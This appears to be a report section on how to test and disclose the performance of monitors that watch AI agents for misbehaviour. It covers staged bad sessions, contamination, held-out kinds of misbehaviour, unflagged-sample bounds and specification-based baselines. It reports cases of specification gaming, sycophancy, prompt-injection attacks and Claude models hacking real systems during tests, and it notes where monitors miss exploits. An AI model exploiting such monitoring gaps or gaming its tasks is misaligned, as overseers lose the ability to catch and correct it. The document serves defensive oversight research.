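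To estimate a detection rate, the operator needs some sessions that are known to contain misbehaviour. One way to get them is to have testers stage bad sessions, which are then mixed into the monitored stream. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 staged sessions, the estimated detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 percent. The estimate applies only to misbehaviour like the staged kind, and it will be too high if the staged sessions look odd for some unrelated reason, such as the testers' writing style.

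Harmless counterparts help expose that problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language model judges on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. A judge that reacts only to the request will flag both responses or neither. To avoid counting ordinary mistakes as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the researchers kept only cases in which a model answered correctly until a cue in the prompt suggested a wrong answer. An operator who plants a session that leaks customer data could also plant one that handles the same data properly.

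Operators can also plant misbehaviour in the reference data to measure how much contamination the monitor can tolerate. They add bad sessions at several rates, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, re-estimate the baseline and threshold each time, and measure detection on other bad sessions of the same kind. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs, this test would have shown detection falling from 95 to 39 percent as cheating rose from 2 to 5 percent of the reference data.

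The test doesn't measure how much contamination the data already contain. If detection is poor before the operator adds anything, existing contamination may be the cause, but so may weak features. Checking the highest-scoring reference cases for contamination is a sensible next step.

### Later periods and unfamiliar misbehaviour

Engineers often split their data at random into one part for calibration and one for testing. Both parts then cover the same weeks, so the test can't measure how the monitor performs after the work changes. An operator who plans to replace the baseline every three months should calibrate on one period and test on data from three months later.

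More flags in the later period show that behaviour has moved away from the baseline, but not whether it got worse. It helps to plant the same bad sessions in both periods, because a change in the misbehaviour then can't explain a fall in their detection rate. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change from week to week without an announced update. They recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

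The operator should also hold out whole kinds of misbehaviour. With five known kinds, engineers can develop the monitor using four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have held out each kind once. This matters most for monitors that learn from labelled examples, but it also applies to anomaly-based monitors if engineers chose the features, layers or threshold by looking at known attacks.

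Yang and colleagues show that a monitor can do well on a familiar test and still miss much of another kind of misbehaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to recognise safety violations in code. Its miss rate for these violations fell from 59 percent to zero, with a false-positive rate of only 3 percent. But the trained model missed 86 percent of specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is set or scored. A model trained on all 153,581 of their examples still missed 70 percent of specification gaming, up from 49 percent before any training.

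When trained on sycophancy instead, the model missed very little of almost any kind of misbehaviour, but it also flagged 64 to 93 percent of acceptable responses, which would make it useless in practice.

Operators come closest to testing for unknown kinds of misbehaviour when they hold out a known kind. The test is still imperfect, because somebody had to think of the held-out kind to collect examples of it.

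### Reading what the monitor didn't flag

To measure how much real misbehaviour the monitor is missing, which none of these tests does, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged actions. If a share p of unflagged actions is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean reviews the operator can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3/n of unflagged actions are bad.

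| Clean reviews | Upper bound on the bad share of unflagged actions | Bad actions this allows per million unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

This bound limits the share of unflagged actions that are bad, which is easy to confuse with the share of bad actions that the monitor misses. In the example with a million actions, the monitor caught 90 bad actions. After 3,000 clean reviews of the rest, up to 990 bad actions could remain, so the reviews can't rule out a detection rate as low as 90 / (90 + 990), or about 8 percent, even though the true rate is 90 percent.

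The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise all the misbehaviour they read. If they notice only half of it, the bound doubles to 6/n. They could realistically miss some, since Claude Opus 4.6 described a benchmark exploit as routine until the researchers explained it. Reading the cases just below the threshold will often reveal more misbehaviour than reading random cases, but it doesn't give a bound on the rest.

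Sampling is good for finding common failures but nearly useless for finding very rare ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that shows the scale involved. Some Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

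Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

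That left about 472 million transcripts that Claude didn't review. Even if 30,000 of them were reviewed and found clean, 47,000 others could still be bad. The better reason to trust the search is that an agent can hardly break into an outside system without an address appearing somewhere in its transcript. A search for sabotaged code would have no equally reliable sign to start from.

### Normal behaviour from a written specification

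A written description of what the agent is for can also serve as a baseline, and it can catch some of what a learned baseline misses because the two miss different things.

| Behaviour | Baseline from the agent's own past | Written specification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has always sent customer lists to a supplier, which company policy forbids | No flag | Flag |
| The agent suddenly approves nearly every refund, each within its limit | Flag | No flag |
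| The agent starts handling a newly permitted kind of refund | Flag | No flag |
| The agent has always approved a fraudster's claims, each within its limit | No flag | No flag |

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, tested this approach at Microsoft. A language model reads the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration, then writes an "Intent Profile" covering the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. When the sources conflict, company policy overrides the role description, which overrides the configuration. An agent may therefore have an email tool but not be allowed to email customer data.

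They tested monitors on about 10,500 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The monitors had to identify the 2,480 runs in which the attack succeeded. The table's detection and false-positive rates use a score threshold of 0.5. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published precision and run counts.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
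|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 70.1% | 11% |
| Record and raw configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 13% |
| Record and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 1% |

The profile raised AUROC by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the record alone. About half of that gain came simply from access to the agent's configuration, and the rest from organising the agent's purpose and limits.

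AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor, compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. It has a lower AUROC than the profile-based monitor but raises far fewer false alarms at this threshold. Its AUROC is 9.1 points short of perfect, and at least 7.9 of those points come from thresholds that would flag more than 1.2 percent of acceptable runs, which an operator worried about rare attacks would never use.

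This doesn't make AlignmentCheck the better monitor, because the two monitors' scores are on different scales and 0.5 is an arbitrary cutoff for both. Copty and colleagues report that their monitor does particularly well at low false-positive rates, so a higher threshold would probably suit it. AgentDojo also favours AlignmentCheck by treating every user request as legitimate. If a user asks a travel agent to look through a colleague's bank statements, an agent that does so is following the request but acting outside its purpose.

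The false-positive rates are also uncertain because only 97 of the runs were free of attacks. Nearly all the other "acceptable" runs were failed attacks, which an operator might want flagged. Even a monitor that flagged none of the 97 could have a false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent (3/97) on ordinary work.

Copty and colleagues tested out-of-scope requests separately, on 887 conversations with 35 invented agents, and had the monitor judge each request before the agent acted. Replacing the raw policies and configuration with a profile raised the share of out-of-scope requests the monitor recognised by 74 percentage points. Most of the newly recognised requests had previously passed as ordinary use. A language model wrote the conversations, and real company policies are likely to be longer and messier than the short summaries in this test.

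A specification can only forbid what someone thought to write down, or what a monitor can reasonably infer from it. Copty and colleagues assume that the policies and configuration are genuine, but not that they are complete or consistent. A specification that limits the size of each refund but not their total will let an agent give away a large sum in small refunds. And if the company gives the agent a new duty without updating the document, the monitor will flag the agent for carrying it out. But a written baseline doesn't come to include the agent's bad habits, so it works well alongside a learned one.

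### Adding a judge that knows what to look for

An operator can also pair an anomaly-based monitor with a language model judge that has a description of the misbehaviour. Suppose each catches 90 percent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, and their errors are independent. In the example with a million actions, 100 of them bad, the results depend on how the operator combines the monitor and the judge.

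| Arrangement | Bad actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly-based monitor alone | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Judge reviews only what the monitor flags | 81 | about 100 |
| Flag anything that either one flags | 99 | about 19,900 |

The second arrangement makes the workload manageable, but it can't recover anything the monitor missed. The third catches more of what the baseline misses but produces twice as many false alarms. Both cases assume that the monitor and the judge fail independently, which is optimistic, because a quiet, ordinary-looking exploit may well get past both for the same reason.

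No one seems to have published a direct test of such pairings. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is close to the second arrangement, although its first stage looked for specific signs of internet access instead of deviations from a baseline. METR's 2025 comparison gives some support to the third arrangement, since a score filter and a language model each found cheating that the other missed.

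Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as judges and found that those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Asking the judges to quote evidence for each accusation helped them catch safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because no single passage proves it. More detailed instructions don't reliably help either. Adding Hodoscope's examples of cheating improved the weakest judge but made the strongest one worse. An operator should test each set of instructions on held-out kinds of misbehaviour before relying on it.

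### What outside reviewers could establish

Most of these tests require access to logs and reference data, which outsiders seldom have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, with sections on the evaluations and limitations of that monitoring. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's main argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review covers monitoring and alignment generally, not anomaly-based monitors specifically.

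Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues partly that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and partly that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm. It lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. Some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

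Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with only a report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion, but they can't measure a detection rate, which would require planting misbehaviour or sampling unflagged transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

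Giving reviewers more access can uncover more specific faults. With some non-public material, METR (2026) reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". A developer could make the same mistake with monitoring by counting unmonitored sessions as clean. Preparing for a review can also help, as when Anthropic discovered the transcripts containing its fourth hacking incident while gathering material for METR.

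But greater access can leave the public with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

For an internal review, Anthropic also gave a Claude model access to internal documents, messages and code and asked whether the draft report misrepresented anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

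### What a developer should disclose

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can check. A baseline is a good place to begin, because the most important facts about it are fairly simple. The following list is this report's own proposal, not an existing standard. For each monitor that it cites as evidence of safety, a developer should publish:

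- **Reference data:** where the data came from, which dates they cover, how many cases people checked, and how much misbehaviour they found.
- **Coverage:** what share of the system's use the monitor examines, and which uses it leaves out.
- **Error rates:** the false-positive rate on recent real use, and the detection rate for each kind of planted misbehaviour, with sample sizes. The developer should say which kinds it held out during development.
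- **Sensitivity:** how many verdicts change under another reasonable baseline, and how detection falls as contamination rises.
- **Unflagged behaviour:** how many randomly chosen cases people read, and what they found.
- **Updates:** how the baseline changes over time, how far it has moved from the original, and when the test results expire.

A monitor can't flag what it never receives, so coverage deserves particular attention. The 133 million contractor chats in The Next Web's headline ran without Anthropic's bioweapon filters. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one gap in the company's classifiers lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. A detection rate measured before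 such a change would not have accounted for the sessions the monitor didn't receive.

The concern that disclosure would help attackers is a fair reason for developers to show exact thresholds and planted examples only to outside reviewers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the age of the reference data or the number of unflagged cases that somebody has read.
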